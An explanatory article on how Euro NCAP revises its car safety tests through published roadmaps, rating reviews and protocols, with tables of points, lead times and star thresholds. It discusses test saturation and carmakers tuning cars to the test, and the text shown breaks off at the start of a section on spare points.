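# Euro NCAP's published roadmaps: how car safety tests are revised on a schedule, and what AI evaluators could take from it

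## What Euro NCAP is and how its tests are revised

The European New Car Assessment Programme (Euro NCAP) is an independent organisation in Leuven, Belgium, that tests the safety of new cars and gives each a rating of up to five stars. Its laboratories crash cars into barriers and poles, measure how hard a bonnet would strike a pedestrian's head, and check on a test track whether a car brakes by itself when a collision is close. Carmakers do not need a star to sell a car in Europe, but nearly all cars sold there have a rating. Since 2009, Euro NCAP has published plans that set out, years ahead, which tests it intends to add.

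### From the first results to five stars

Van Ratingen, Williams and colleagues (2016) recall in *The European New Car Assessment Programme* that European law in the mid-1990s required only one full-scale crash test, an impact into a rigid block. Its sole purpose was to limit how far the steering column moved into the cabin. Michiel van Ratingen is Euro NCAP's secretary general, and his co-authors work for the programme, its members or its laboratories, so this is an insider account. Researchers working for several European governments had developed more realistic front, side and pedestrian tests, but these were not yet law. The United States had run a consumer crash-test programme since 1979, and in Germany the motoring club ADAC and a car magazine were publishing their own crash results.

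The UK Department for Transport set up Euro NCAP, and the Swedish road administration, the international motoring federation FIA and a body called International Testing joined it in November 1996. The first results, for seven small cars, came out in February 1997, and some carmakers attacked them. In July 1997 the Volvo S40 earned four stars for occupant protection, then the maximum, although critics had claimed that the criteria were too severe for any car ever to do so.

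After that, the carmakers' resistance faded, and they began to pay for tests of their own models. In June 2001 the Renault Laguna became the first car to earn five stars for occupant protection. That score had become possible once Euro NCAP added a test in which the car slides sideways into a pole.

### Who runs it, who pays, and what the law requires

Euro NCAP describes itself as neither a government agency nor part of the car industry. According to van Ratingen and colleagues, it had twelve members in 2015: six national governments (the UK, Germany, France, Sweden, the Netherlands and Luxembourg), the regional government of Catalonia, the FIA, the German and Italian motoring clubs, Consumers International, and Thatcham, a British research centre for motor insurers. Two more joined in 2022.

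Euro NCAP's *Vehicle Specification, Sponsorship, Testing and Retesting Protocol* (2015) requires whoever nominates a car for testing to pay for it. Each member must sponsor at least one model a year. Carmakers often sponsor their own models, mainly so that the star rating is published in time for the launch, and they have the exclusive right to sponsor a model until twelve months before its release.

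Carmakers therefore pay for some of the tests of their own products, which invites suspicion. The 2015 rules partly address this by limiting what a sponsor may choose. The sponsor picks the model, but Euro NCAP uses sales and equipment data to determine which version to test. It starts from the best-selling version and counts only safety equipment that is standard across the whole range, so a carmaker cannot earn the basic rating by adding optional extras. The carmaker supplies the data, though, and Euro NCAP asks it to confirm them every year while the rating is valid.

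Euro NCAP's star rating is voluntary and graded, unlike type approval, the pass-or-fail legal minimum that a car must meet before it can be sold in Europe. The rating scale starts roughly at that minimum. According to SWOV's *How does Euro NCAP contribute to road safety*, a page by the Dutch road safety institute, cars that only meet the approval requirements receive no stars.

Euro NCAP and regulation have influenced each other from the beginning. Euro NCAP based its first tests on the same research procedures that lawmakers used for the front and side impact rules of October 1998, then made the tests harsher or added ones that the law lacked. In its 2017 plan, Euro NCAP aimed to reward higher performance on a faster timescale than regulation. For example, EU law now requires speed assistance, which informs drivers of the speed limit and helps them keep to it. From 2026, Euro NCAP also checks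 on real roads whether the car displays the correct limit (Euro NCAP, 2025).

No law requires carmakers to earn stars, but they pursue them partly because a poor rating brings bad publicity. The Rover 100 got one star for adult occupants in 1997, sold poorly afterwards and soon went out of production. Fleet owners, insurers and tax agencies also use the ratings, so a missing star can reduce sales to more than just the private buyers who read test reports. And once rivals have five stars, four starts to look like a flaw. Van Ratingen (2016), in *Euro NCAP for safer cars*, called the rating a "de facto industry standard" and put five-star cars at 73 per cent of new car sales in the EU in the first quarter of that year. Only 4 per cent of the cars sold had no rating.

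In its first published plan, *Moving Forward* (2009), Euro NCAP said it was unsure whether its ratings had given buyers the insight they were meant to give. It also observed that carmakers striving for the best result had become a more direct audience than consumers. If that is right, much of the ratings' effect comes through engineers, who read the test procedures closely and design cars to meet them.

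### Why a fixed test wears out

A test is useful to a buyer only while it has headroom, meaning room to tell better products from merely good ones. By 2007 so many cars had five stars for adult protection that the rating distinguished between them less each year, and van Ratingen and colleagues note that media interest in the results was falling. A test is saturated when the leading products all score near the top, as they did here. High scores for adult protection also hid slow progress in other areas. Pedestrian protection had its own star rating, but carmakers had been unwilling to invest in it, and no car earned four stars for it until 2005.

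This wear is partly good news, because cars reached the top of the scale largely by becoming safer. But some of it comes from tuning to the test, which means designing a car to score higher under test conditions without a matching gain outside them. Knee protection is the clearest early example. Euro NCAP's seating procedure places the dummies so precisely that in a frontal crash their knees always hit the same small areas of the panel below the dashboard. Carmakers knew this and generally kept those areas free of hazards. Studies of real accidents showed that people hit their knees on almost any part of the panel they can reach, and the parts that no dummy touched often held hard structures, especially around the steering column. Euro NCAP responded by inspecting the whole panel and deducting points for hazards wherever they were. In 2007 it added a separate test that let carmakers show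 that the panel was safe for people of different sizes.

According to *Moving Forward*, a significant percentage of cars came close to full points for side impact up to 2008, although deaths and serious injuries in side collisions remained high. Euro NCAP concluded that its barrier test no longer pushed cars beyond what the law required. Carmakers may have tuned their cars to the test, or the test may have become too easy or represented the wrong crashes. The scores alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

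A test can also lose its headroom when the law starts to require the feature being tested. Euro NCAP began giving credit in 2009 for electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to stop a skid. It knew this credit would soon be obsolete, because the EU was about to make the system compulsory on new types of car.

In *Moving Forward*, Euro NCAP's members also warned more generally that "over-optimization to Euro NCAP ratings" might draw attention away from other safety work, such as better roads and better driver behaviour, and that carmakers might drop improvements that didn't earn a visible extra star. Euro NCAP still has this concern after several rounds of new tests. In CarExpert's *Euro NCAP to stop automakers gaming crash tests with real world testing*, it speaks of the need to get away from "single point optimisations".

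### The overall rating of 2009

The old scheme also had no place for equipment that prevents crashes, and van Ratingen and colleagues consider this the weakness that finally forced a change. In 2009 Euro NCAP merged its three star ratings into one overall rating with four assessment areas, which it called boxes. Three covered adult occupants, child occupants and pedestrians, as the old ratings had. The fourth, safety assist, covered seat-belt reminders, speed limiters and stability control. It later included much of the testing of autonomous emergency braking (AEB), which brakes the car when a collision is imminent.

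A car earned a percentage of the available points in each box. To get a given number of stars, it needed a high enough weighted total and a minimum score in every box, called the balance threshold. A car that protected its driver very well but did badly for pedestrians could no longer get five stars.

The new structure made revision much easier, because Euro NCAP could add a test to a box or raise a threshold without inventing a sixth star or another separate rating. Its 2022 plan, *Vision 2030*, describes the method as continuously updating the contents of each box and adjusting the thresholds to encourage better performance while keeping five stars within reach. Euro NCAP judged that this had broadly worked but had made the scheme steadily more complicated. In 2026 it replaced the boxes with four stages: safe driving, crash avoidance, crash protection and post-crash safety. Each stage has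 its own minimum score, so the rating still requires balanced performance.

### Roadmap, rating review and protocol

Three kinds of document carry a revision from idea to test track, and they differ in how firmly they commit anyone.

Euro NCAP's revisions start with a roadmap, a multi-year plan of the test areas it intends to add or change, with expected dates. Euro NCAP draws up this statement of intent with its members after hearing from carmakers and suppliers. The 2009 roadmap left the details to later project plans and did not commit to including any new test in the rating. Its dates were for the delivery of a finished test procedure, so carmakers could not tell from them when a test would start to affect star ratings. By 2017 the dates marked a test's expected first use in the rating, which is far more useful to someone planning a new model. Euro NCAP still cautioned in *Vision 2030*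 that its timeline was not "set in stone".

The next step is the rating review, which turns the roadmap into points, weights and star thresholds for named years. A Ratings Group does this work and Euro NCAP's board approves the result. In the review of Roadmap 2025, which Euro NCAP (2020) issued in amended form, the group's twelve named members came from Euro NCAP, its member organisations and its test laboratories, and none came from a carmaker. Engineers can design to the figures in a review, but the figures are provisional. Some of the tests behind the Roadmap 2025 figures did not exist yet, and the group warned that it would have to confirm the figures nearer the date.

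A protocol is a document that sets out how Euro NCAP runs or scores a single test, such as the speed, the dummy, the barrier and the limits for each measurement. Euro NCAP scores each car under the protocols in force in the year it is assessed. Under the 2015 sponsorship rules, if a member's test of a car cannot be finished within that year, the following year's protocols apply.

Child presence detection, a system that senses a child left alone in a parked car and raises an alarm, went through the roadmap, the rating review and the protocol. The September 2017 roadmap listed it as a feature to be rewarded in 2022. The June 2020 rating review moved it to 2023 and gave it four of the 49 points for child occupants. Under the protocol that followed, a carmaker could score from 2023 with either direct or indirect sensing, but from 2025 only with sensors that detect a living being directly.

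### The dates of the roadmaps and the pace of updates

Euro NCAP has published four roadmaps. Van Ratingen and colleagues date the second to 2014, but the programme's own timeline lists *Roadmap 2016-2020* (2015) under December 2015. The most likely explanation is that it was first published in 2014 and revised the next year, since the 2017 roadmap cites a "Revision 1" from 2015.

| Published | Roadmap | Years covered | Interval between rating updates |
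|---|---|---|---|
| December 2009 | *Moving Forward* | 2010–2015 | One year |
| 2015 (first version 2014) | *Roadmap 2016-2020* | 2016–2020 | Two years, from 2016 |
| September 2017 | *Roadmap 2025* | 2020–2025 | Two years, as planned |
| November 2022 | *Vision 2030* | 2026 onwards | Three years, from 2026 |

The interval in the last column applies to the protocols and the rating as a whole, but individual tests can last far longer. Euro NCAP (2020) presented that year's new tests in May, retiring a frontal crash test it had used for 23 years.

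The updates have become less frequent and larger. In the 2020 review, the Ratings Group said that moving to updates every two years had made the rating more stable, but might also have made each update more substantial. Euro NCAP says it moved to three years because protocols and test equipment take time to develop. The change was smaller in practice than it sounds, since the main updates before 2026, in 2020 and 2023, were already three years apart. A longer interval gives carmakers a stable target while they develop a model, but it also gives them more time to learn exactly what the test measures.

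Announcing the tests in advance has the same benefit and risk. Van Ratingen and colleagues take the Volvo S40 as proof that carmakers can greatly improve safety when they have clear targets and enough time, which they say need not mean years. The knee tests are a reason for caution, because engineers knew where the dummy would strike and often left hazards everywhere else. A roadmap tells engineers earlier what the next test will cover. They can use the extra time to make the car safer or to fit it to the procedure, and the score goes up either way, so a higher score alone does not show whether the early announcement made cars safer.

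## Choosing the next tests and announcing them years ahead

### Drawing up the plan

Euro NCAP wrote its first roadmap in less than a year. Its members discussed priorities from December 2008 to March 2009, carmakers and suppliers commented, and the board adopted the plan with minor changes in October 2009. Euro NCAP acknowledged that the priorities reflected its members' "combined opinions", not formal assessments of how much harm each proposed test might prevent. It planned to assess the effectiveness of new tests afterwards, with reviews at least every two to three years.

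Crash data and known faults in the existing tests still influenced these discussions. Euro NCAP's own frontal crash test, for example, pushed carmakers to build large cars stiffer than small ones, and its higher test speed had made this worse. The difference in stiffness is bad for the people in the smaller car when the two collide, so the members made protecting the other car's occupants one of their goals. They were willing to act as a precaution where the evidence was contradictory, as they had already done for whiplash, an injury that researchers did not understand well.

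Euro NCAP also considered itself too small to develop entirely new knowledge in an acceptable time, so it had to be opportunistic and take research and test tools from its members, insurers, government research groups and the car industry. It still does this. For example, its plan for 2026 onwards included a test for pedal misapplication, in which a driver presses the accelerator by mistake, mostly while parking or pulling away. Euro NCAP acknowledged that such crashes are relatively rare in European statistics, though under-reported and likely to increase as drivers get older. But Japan's rating programme had rewarded a countermeasure since 2018, so Euro NCAP had a test to build on, and cars that already had automatic braking would need no significant extra hardware.

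Euro NCAP tests a hazard sooner when someone has already worked out how to test for it. It considered rain, fog and low sun important in real traffic but difficult to test, especially repeatably, so it decided only to start gathering evidence on how bad weather affects driver assistance.

Euro NCAP has consulted industry on every plan. For the 2017 roadmap, it discussed its first ideas with industry face to face before publishing. It started on the next roadmap in early 2020 and meant to publish it in 2021, but the pandemic limited these meetings and the plan came out in November 2022. In that plan, Euro NCAP also gave public feedback as one reason for looking at how easily people can use a car's ordinary controls. Since 2026, a car has needed physical controls for functions such as the indicators, wipers and horn to get a top rating, according to *Euro NCAP* (2026), an article by the European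 Transport Safety Council (ETSC), which campaigns for road safety.

Euro NCAP chose its 2026 crash-avoidance tests more systematically than before. *Integrating Robustness in Euro NCAP 2026 Crash Avoidance Assessment*, by Palao, Schram and colleagues, describes three years of work by a group of test laboratories, carmakers and technical experts. Palao and Schram both work for Euro NCAP. The group drew on crash databases from all the member countries, academic research, exploratory work by the laboratories and pilot tests at several proving grounds. It judged each candidate test by whether it was relevant to the causes of real crashes, whether it could challenge current designs, and whether laboratories could run it repeatably with reasonable effort. These criteria leave much room for opinion, but they are explicit, and requiring a test to challenge current designs helps to preserve headroom.

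### How a new technology gets into the rating

In 2009, Euro NCAP set out three steps for bringing a new subject into its programme: first communicate about it, then assess it simply, and later introduce a more advanced assessment. It was cautious mainly because of crash-avoidance systems, whose limits and effect on real accidents were much less well documented than those of airbags or seat belts.

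Assisted driving, in which the car steers and keeps its distance while the driver supervises, later followed much the same path. In 2017 Euro NCAP expected the first automated systems to go on sale before it could finish its test procedures, so it planned to start by explaining to consumers what the systems could and could not do. In 2020 it launched a separate grading for assisted driving that did not affect a car's star rating. For 2026 it planned to link the two. A highly graded system that came as standard would raise a car's score for safe driving, while a system that did badly at keeping the driver engaged would lower it, even if it was an optional extra.

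Euro NCAP also had to decide how to learn about a new technology. It could set up a subgroup to study the technology and write a protocol, or adopt results from others, such as the insurers' working group on crash avoidance. It could also use Beyond NCAP, later called Euro NCAP Advanced, in which a carmaker submitted a new technology with evidence that it worked. Euro NCAP preferred this last option for technologies including lane departure warning, blind-spot detection, adaptive headlamps and devices that stop a drunk driver from starting the car.

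Beyond NCAP gave a carmaker some credit for inventing technology that no test covered yet. The first evidence Euro NCAP saw came from the company with the most to gain, so Euro NCAP kept this credit separate from the stars. To enter the star rating, a technology also needed adequate proof of its performance on real roads and a protocol that did not favour any particular technical solution. "Most technologies today are promises rather than realities," Euro NCAP wrote, and it did not expect to add any of them to the rating before 2013, about three years after the scheme was due to start.

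### From crash statistics to an announced test: the reversing car

The test for cars that reverse into pedestrians began with insurance data. German insurers had found that up to 17 per cent of vehicle collisions that injured a pedestrian happened at the rear of the car, typically at low speed in driveways and car parks. Of the victims, 63 per cent were elderly and 6 per cent were children under 12. Euro NCAP cited these figures in its 2017 roadmap, along with an estimate that reversing cars might seriously injure 1,400 pedestrians a year across Europe.

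That is only about 1 per cent of the 135,000 people who, according to the same Euro NCAP document, are seriously injured on European roads each year. The number of victims alone would hardly have made this test a priority. But the insurers had also concluded that a system that detects a person behind the car and brakes could prevent many of these accidents, and their international research council had done work on testing that Euro NCAP could build on. In September 2017 Euro NCAP announced that it would add a reversing scenario to its tests of AEB for pedestrians in 2020.

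Nine months later, in its June 2018 rating review, Euro NCAP gave the reversing test two of the 54 points available for protecting vulnerable road users in 2020 and 2021. The other pedestrian braking tests had seven points and the cyclist tests had nine. A car could earn any of these points only if it scored at least 22 of the 36 points for its physical design, which laboratories measure by striking the front of the car with artificial heads and legs. Euro NCAP lowered that requirement to 18 points in June 2020.

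The small weight suits the modest number of serious injuries. It also made the test easy to ignore, since a carmaker that did nothing about reversing would lose less than 4 per cent of the available score in that assessment area. A working draft of the 2026 test plan, which Palao and colleagues reproduce, still includes the reversing scenario, with the car moving at up to 8 km/h and the pedestrian standing still or walking.

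### What Euro NCAP fixes early and what it leaves open

A roadmap mixes firm commitments with guesses. In 2017 Euro NCAP said it would keep to the major updates it had already announced for 2020. These included a new frontal crash test with a moving barrier and a more advanced dummy, a heavier and faster barrier in the side test, and a first assessment of how well a car protects people on the side away from the impact.

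Euro NCAP was less sure about anything that depended on others. Automatic emergency steering, for example, needed a change in international vehicle rules. Euro NCAP planned to start in 2020 with systems that help a driver who is already steering to avoid a crash, and to wait until at least 2022 before testing cars that swerve by themselves. It gave 2024 as the date for V2X, the exchange of safety messages between vehicles and with the road infrastructure. When it set that date, the industry had not settled on a wireless standard, and carmakers did not seem to be prioritizing the technology in Europe.

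The Ratings Group was even more cautious. In 2018 it called the introduction dates "informed assumptions" and set no detailed figures for 2024 and 2025. It cited uncertainty over V2X, a coming revision of EU safety law, and Euro NCAP's plan to organise the rating more around types of crash than individual technologies.

The plans for 2029 are similarly uneven. In *Implementation of Equitable Occupant Protection in the Euro NCAP Consumer Rating Scheme*, Ellway, Sandner and colleagues report a decision to raise the weight of the moving barrier in the frontal test from 1,400 to 1,550 kg, because cars have become heavier. Two new dummies are still under consideration, one representing a small woman in a frontal crash and the other an average-sized woman hit from behind. Euro NCAP must first establish whether they are durable, give repeatable readings and justify their cost. Carmakers can start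 designing for the heavier barrier but can prepare for the dummies only in a general way.

### Lead time and the time it takes to develop a car

Lead times vary widely, even within one roadmap. The table gives the lead times Euro NCAP first planned, assuming each change would take effect in January of the year named.

| Change | Announced | Planned to count from | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversing-pedestrian test | September 2017 | 2020 | Just over 2 years |
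| Child presence detection | September 2017 | 2022 | Just over 4 years |
| V2X communication | September 2017 | 2024 | Just over 6 years |
| Rating in four stages | November 2022 | 2026 | Just over 3 years |
| Heavier barrier in the frontal test | 2026 | 2029 | Up to 3 years |

These figures count from the first announcement, so they overstate how much notice carmakers had of the details. Carmakers had only about a year and a half's notice of how many points the reversing test was worth.

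Whether two or three years' notice is enough depends on how long a carmaker takes to develop a model, and Euro NCAP's 2009, 2017 and 2022 roadmaps give no figure for this. If a model launched in January 2026 took more than about three years to develop, design work was already under way when Euro NCAP announced the four-stage rating, so the carmaker could not have planned for it from the outset.

Late notice matters because carmakers start using the protocols early in development. According to *A Survey on Modelling of Automotive Radar Sensors for Virtual Test*, engineers run Euro NCAP's tests in simulation as early as the concept phase, to work out how a car should perceive its surroundings. Some changes are easier to make late than others. If Euro NCAP is right that preventing pedal misapplication needs little new hardware, a carmaker could probably add that feature near the end of development.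 A heavier crash-test barrier may require changes to the car's body, which are presumably much harder to make then.

Test laboratories also need notice. In *Vision 2030*, Euro NCAP noted that even incremental additions to the braking and lane-keeping tests would require time to validate new equipment and, in some cases, alter the test tracks.

### How tests leave the programme

Each new test adds to the cost of rating a car. In 2022 Euro NCAP responded to its rising costs with a "scrap and build" policy of removing old tests, where possible, as it introduced new ones.

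Tests often become candidates for removal because the law now requires the technology they assess. The EU's General Safety Regulation sets out safety equipment that a car must have for type approval, and its 2019 revision made compulsory a range of technologies that Euro NCAP had been promoting. One was intelligent speed assistance, which ETSC notes has been mandatory for new types of car since 2022. Euro NCAP planned to remove from its speed assistance protocol everything that overlapped with the law and to concentrate on what the law did not require, especially systems that actively slow the car. It also considered dropping the more basic AEB scenarios that the regulation covered, to make room for harder ones.

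The same thing happened to a full crash test. In 2015 Euro NCAP began crashing cars at 50 km/h into a rigid wall across their full width. Once regulation required such a test, Euro NCAP replaced it, from 2026, with a crash at 35 km/h into a deformable barrier. To explain the lower speed, Ellway and colleagues point to research showing that a significant proportion of injuries occur in relatively mild crashes, and that older occupants run about twice the risk of younger ones. The new test is meant to encourage seat belts and airbags that adapt to the person and the severity of the crash, instead of working best for an average man in a severe crash.

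A new law does not always make a test redundant. Updated international rules for head restraints include an optional test that simulates a rear-end crash, but Euro NCAP expected few carmakers to choose it, so it saw continued value in its own whiplash test. It simplified that test after a review comparing whiplash ratings with real-world performance suggested it could use fewer measurements and fewer simulated crashes without much loss. Evidence of this kind is a good reason to simplify a test, and it requires data on real injuries.

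High scores are a weaker reason to drop a test. In 2022 Euro NCAP said it was reviewing the pole test under "scrap and build", but it kept the test for 2026. Ellway and colleagues report very high scores in both side impact tests. Yet side collisions account for 28 to 38 per cent of serious injuries and deaths, and in a few tests the dummy's head still strikes the pole because the airbag has collapsed. The working group is now looking for ways to make the side tests more severe in 2029.

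Regulators may soon make more of Euro NCAP's tests compulsory. ETSC wants the European Commission to base the next revision of the General Safety Regulation on the 2026 protocols, arguing that voluntary ratings are no substitute for legislation. If the Commission agrees, some of today's tests will become legal minimums and Euro NCAP will again need new ones for its ratings.

### Whether announcing early is a good idea

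The case for announcing tests early is mostly about investment. In its 2018 review, the Ratings Group argued that it had to make assumptions about the future to turn an open-ended safety problem into a well-defined one that engineers could solve. A carmaker that knows a test is coming can commit money to it, and a supplier can expand production of a sensor with more confidence that customers will want it. Euro NCAP made a related argument in 2017 for a proposed truck safety label, which it hoped would make safety equipment cheaper by creating large-scale demand. Palao and colleagues add that phasing in the harder crash-avoidance tests from 2026 to 2029 gives carmakers a predictable plan and spares them an unmanageable jump in complexity.

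One objection is that the plan follows what the industry already sells. In 2017 Euro NCAP based its new tests on how technology in the fleet was developing, and it intended to start driver monitoring with systems already on the market. Euro NCAP's *What's new from 2026?* again gives reflecting the latest technology in new cars as one reason for change. Such a roadmap mainly speeds up the spread of technology that some carmaker has already developed. That can prevent many injuries, because equipment once optional on expensive models becomes standard on ordinary ones. But it does little where nobody has a product ready, as with V2X.

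Euro NCAP sometimes goes further. From 2026 it gives bonus points for cushioning the windscreen pillars, which can badly injure a pedestrian or cyclist. It ran trials on cars without this protection and concluded that engineers could build it in.

The other objection is that companies help to shape the targets they will have to meet. Ellway and colleagues, who wrote on behalf of Euro NCAP's crash protection working groups, include employees of Volvo Cars and of Joyson Safety Systems, which supplies airbags and seat belts. Driver monitoring is a clearer case. In *European NCAP Program Developments to Address Driver Distraction, Drowsiness and Sudden Sickness* (2021), Fredriksson, Lenné and colleagues set out how Euro NCAP could test it. One of the organisations behind the paper was Seeing Machines, which sells driver-monitoring cameras. They argued for tracking the driver's eyes directly,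 because people often look down at a phone without moving their head. The argument is sound, but it favours the company's product. They proposed that Euro NCAP at first rely largely on a dossier of evidence from the carmaker, with selected track tests, because testing enough different drivers on a track would be impractical.

These tests would be hard to write without the people who build the systems, but Euro NCAP keeps some distance from them. Carmakers sit in the working groups that develop test methods, but not in the Ratings Group. Euro NCAP postponed or softened some requirements for 2023 during negotiations, yet it still expected the rest to be "insurmountable for some manufacturers". Carmakers' interests also differ, since a company that is ahead of its rivals in a technology has good reason to support a demanding test for it. A long lead time gives the others a chance to catch up.

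## Setting the points and the star thresholds

How much a test will matter depends on the points and star thresholds in the rating review, so a carmaker can learn little about that from the test's place on the roadmap.

### How many points a test is worth

In its 2018 review, the group said it allotted points to new tests according to their potential safety benefit, how well it expected the systems to perform, and the limitations of the test itself. One limitation Euro NCAP mentions is the maturity of the target, meaning the dummy pedestrian, cyclist or vehicle that a laboratory puts in the car's path. If a radar or camera registers the target differently from a real person or vehicle, a poor score may be caused by the test, so it would be unfair to give that test many points.

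The review contains no formula for converting these considerations into points, so the group set the numbers by judgement. But some later changes fit the considerations. In June 2018 the group planned to give three of the 18 points for safety assist to systems that avoid head-on collisions with other cars. In June 2020 Euro NCAP cut this to one point and moved the other two to the rear-end and crossing tests. It did not explain this change specifically, but said in general that it now knew more about which new technologies and test tools would be available.

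The group also reduced the points for some basic tests. A car that braked in time for an adult pedestrian stepping out from the near side of the road could earn 1.2 points in 2018 and 2019, 0.5 from 2020 and, in the tentative plan, 0.25 from 2023. (These figures exclude three other points for pedestrian tests, which did not change.) Over the same years, the plan introduced a test with a pedestrian in the path of a turning car, worth one point at first and later two. The group probably made these changes because most new cars could already handle the simpler case.

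A point is worth more in some assessment areas than in others. Euro NCAP converted each area's score into a percentage of the points available, which from 2020 to 2022 ranged from 16 for safety assist to 54 for vulnerable road users (pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists). One point was therefore worth more than six percentage points in safety assist but less than two for vulnerable road users. As a result, the two points for the reversing test, which fell under vulnerable road users, counted for less than one point for driver monitoring, which fell under safety assist.

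Euro NCAP can also change the limits inside a test. A crash-test dummy's reading earns full points if it is better than one limit and none if it is worse than another. According to Ellway and colleagues, the original limits for chest compression of the average-sized male dummy in a frontal crash were 22 and 50 mm, which corresponded to a 5 and a 50 per cent risk of serious injury. In 2015 Euro NCAP lowered the 50 mm limit to 42 mm, which corresponded to a 25 per cent risk. If points fall in a straight line between the limits, this change cut the score of a car with 40 mm of compression from 36 to 10 per cent of the available points, although the severity of the test and the points table stayed the same.

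### From points to stars

The Ratings Group set the balance thresholds from the test results of recently rated cars and from projections of how future cars would perform. These were the minimums for five stars under the last two versions of the old scheme:

| Years | Adult occupants | Child occupants | Vulnerable road users | Safety assist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020–2022 | 80% | 80% | 60% | 70% |
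| 2023–2024 | 80% | 80% | 70% | 70% |

All four minimums dropped by ten percentage points for each star fewer. Euro NCAP now used the weighted total, which had counted towards the stars in 2009, only to pick the best car in each class every year. Counting it towards the stars would not have changed any rating. Adult protection had a weight of 40 per cent and the other areas 20 per cent each, so a car that just met the four five-star minimums for 2020 had a weighted total of 0.4 × 80 + 0.2 × 80 + 0.2 × 60 + 0.2 × 70 = 74 per cent, exactly the overall minimum for five stars.

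The group also used the thresholds to make some equipment almost compulsory, because it wanted only well-equipped cars with AEB to be able to get four or five stars. In 2020, six of the 16 points for safety assist were for avoiding collisions with other cars. A car without AEB could get at most ten points, or 62.5 per cent, so five stars were impossible and four required nearly full marks for everything else. From 2023 these tests were worth nine of the 18 points, so four stars became impossible too.

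Setting thresholds partly from forecasts is risky because the forecasts can be wrong. In June 2018 Euro NCAP announced that the five-star minimum for vulnerable road users would rise from 60 to 70 per cent in 2020, to reflect the tests it was adding. Five months later it changed the thresholds for that period, and the minimum stayed at 60 per cent until 2023. With 54 points available, a car needed 32.4 points instead of 37.8. Euro NCAP recorded the change in the review's revision table without giving a reason. Carmakers that had planned for 70 per cent may have spent money on points they did not need, unlike those that had waited.

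### Two ways to make five stars harder

Euro NCAP can raise the percentage a car needs or add tests so that an unchanged car scores a smaller share of the points. For vulnerable road users, it did both in 2023. It raised the five-star minimum from 60 to 70 per cent and added nine points for avoiding motorcycles, which increased the total from 54 to 63. The number of points needed for five stars therefore rose by more than a third, from 32.4 to 44.1.

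The table shows separately how each of the two changes affects how many stars an illustrative car qualifies for in this area. The car scores 36 points and has no ability to avoid motorcycles.

| Five-star minimum | 54 points available (car scores 67%) | 63 points available (car scores 57%) |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Five stars | Four stars |
| 70% | Four stars | Three stars |

Either change alone would have taken one star from the car, and together they took two. Because the weakest area decided the overall rating, the car would have dropped to three stars however well it protected its occupants.

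Even so, a carmaker could ignore motorcycles. A car with no points for them needed 44.1 of the other 54, or about 82 per cent, to stay at five-star level, which is hard but possible. Adding a test to an area makes it harder to neglect that type of crash, but a carmaker can make up the points elsewhere unless the test has its own minimum score.

The illustrative car would probably not have kept exactly 36 points, because Euro NCAP also redistributed points within the area. It cut the head-impact tests from 24 points to 18, including six for a new assessment of cyclists' heads, and raised the leg-impact tests from 12 points to 18. Suppose the car had earned ten of its 36 points for braking, 22 for head impacts and four for leg impacts. If it earned the same share of the points in each kind of test under the new allocation, its total would fall to 32.5, or 52 per cent. Had it originally earned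 14 points for head impacts and 12 for leg impacts, its total would rise to 38.5, or 61 per cent, enough for four stars. These figures are rough because Euro NCAP was also revising the impact tests.

Euro NCAP can make a rating stricter without changing the total by moving points between tests. Adult protection was worth 38 points in both 2019 and 2020, but in 2020 the side-barrier and pole tests fell from eight points each to six. A car with full marks in both lost four points, over a tenth of the total for that area. Euro NCAP now gave four points for protecting people on the side away from the impact. This approach suits tests in which most cars already do well, because Euro NCAP can keep checking that protection hasn't worsened while giving carmakers more reason to work on something else.

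Raising the percentage is simpler than adding tests, but it mostly pushes carmakers to do better in tests they already know. This is useful when cars still have room to improve in those tests. When scores are near the top of the scale, it may mainly encourage carmakers to tune their cars for the last few points. New tests are more likely to improve safety in crashes that carmakers have neglected, though they make every rating more expensive.

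### The four-stage scheme of 2026

On 26 November 2025 Euro NCAP announced its largest revision since the overall rating began in 2009, to take effect at the start of 2026. The announcement is unlikely to have surprised carmakers, because the board had approved the points and thresholds in December 2023 and the protocol for the overall rating was dated June 2025.

The four stages follow the course of a crash, an approach inspired by William Haddon, who treated injury prevention as a problem of epidemiology. Each stage has 100 points, so a point is now worth one percentage point in all four.

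| Stage | How the 100 points are divided |
|---|---|
| Safe driving | Occupant monitoring 30, driver engagement 30, vehicle assistance 40 |
| Crash avoidance | Frontal collisions 60, lane departure 20, low-speed collisions 20 |
| Crash protection | Frontal impact 40, side impact 35, rear impact 5, pedestrians and cyclists 20 |
| Post-crash safety | Rescue information 40, post-crash intervention 25, getting people out of the car 35 |

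In the safe driving category, a car earns more points if it continuously tracks the driver's eyes and head and adjusts its assistance systems when the driver is distracted. It can also gain points for detecting that the driver is impaired by drink or drugs, and for stopping safely if the driver no longer responds. The crash avoidance category now covers how smoothly the systems intervene in ordinary driving, because consumers had complained about intrusive systems. It also includes a test in which someone opens a car door into a cyclist's path. For post-crash safety, electric door handles must still work after an impact, and the automatic emergency call must include the number of people in the car.

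To limit the disruption, the Ratings Group first regrouped the existing tests under the new headings and recalculated their points, and only then added new content (Euro NCAP, 2023). Euro NCAP also changed how cars earn points in crash tests. Ellway and colleagues explain that, for adults, the old method used the worse of the driver's and front passenger's results for each part of the body. The new method scores every seat separately, so a carmaker gains from improving the better-protected seat too. The drawback is that good protection in one seat can partly make up for poor protection in another.

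Euro NCAP introduced the higher thresholds in steps for the first two stages, which it calls a soft landing. For five stars, a car needs at least:

| Year | Safe driving | Crash avoidance | Crash protection | Post-crash safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 60% | 70% | 80% | 80% |
| 2027 | 70% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 2028 onwards | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |

As before, every minimum drops by ten percentage points with each lower star rating. Euro NCAP warned in 2023 that these figures might need minor corrections, since it had tested only a few cars under that year's protocols and had to make several assumptions. It has not corrected them so far. Euro NCAP's *Overall Assessment Protocol* (2025) contains the same thresholds and main point totals, and so does the version now in force, Euro NCAP's *Overall Assessment Protocol* (2026), dated July.

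The stages are weighted 20, 20, 50 and 10 per cent, in the order of the table, but again only for choosing the best car in each class. A car's star rating is set by its weakest stage, so post-crash safety can lower the rating by as many stars as crash protection, which has five times its weight. In the post-crash stage, 35 of the 100 points are for rescue sheets, which emergency crews use to deal with a particular model. A car with none of these points could score at most 65 per cent and get no more than three stars. Providing the sheets would cost a carmaker far less than fixing a weak body structure.

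### Spare points and extra limits

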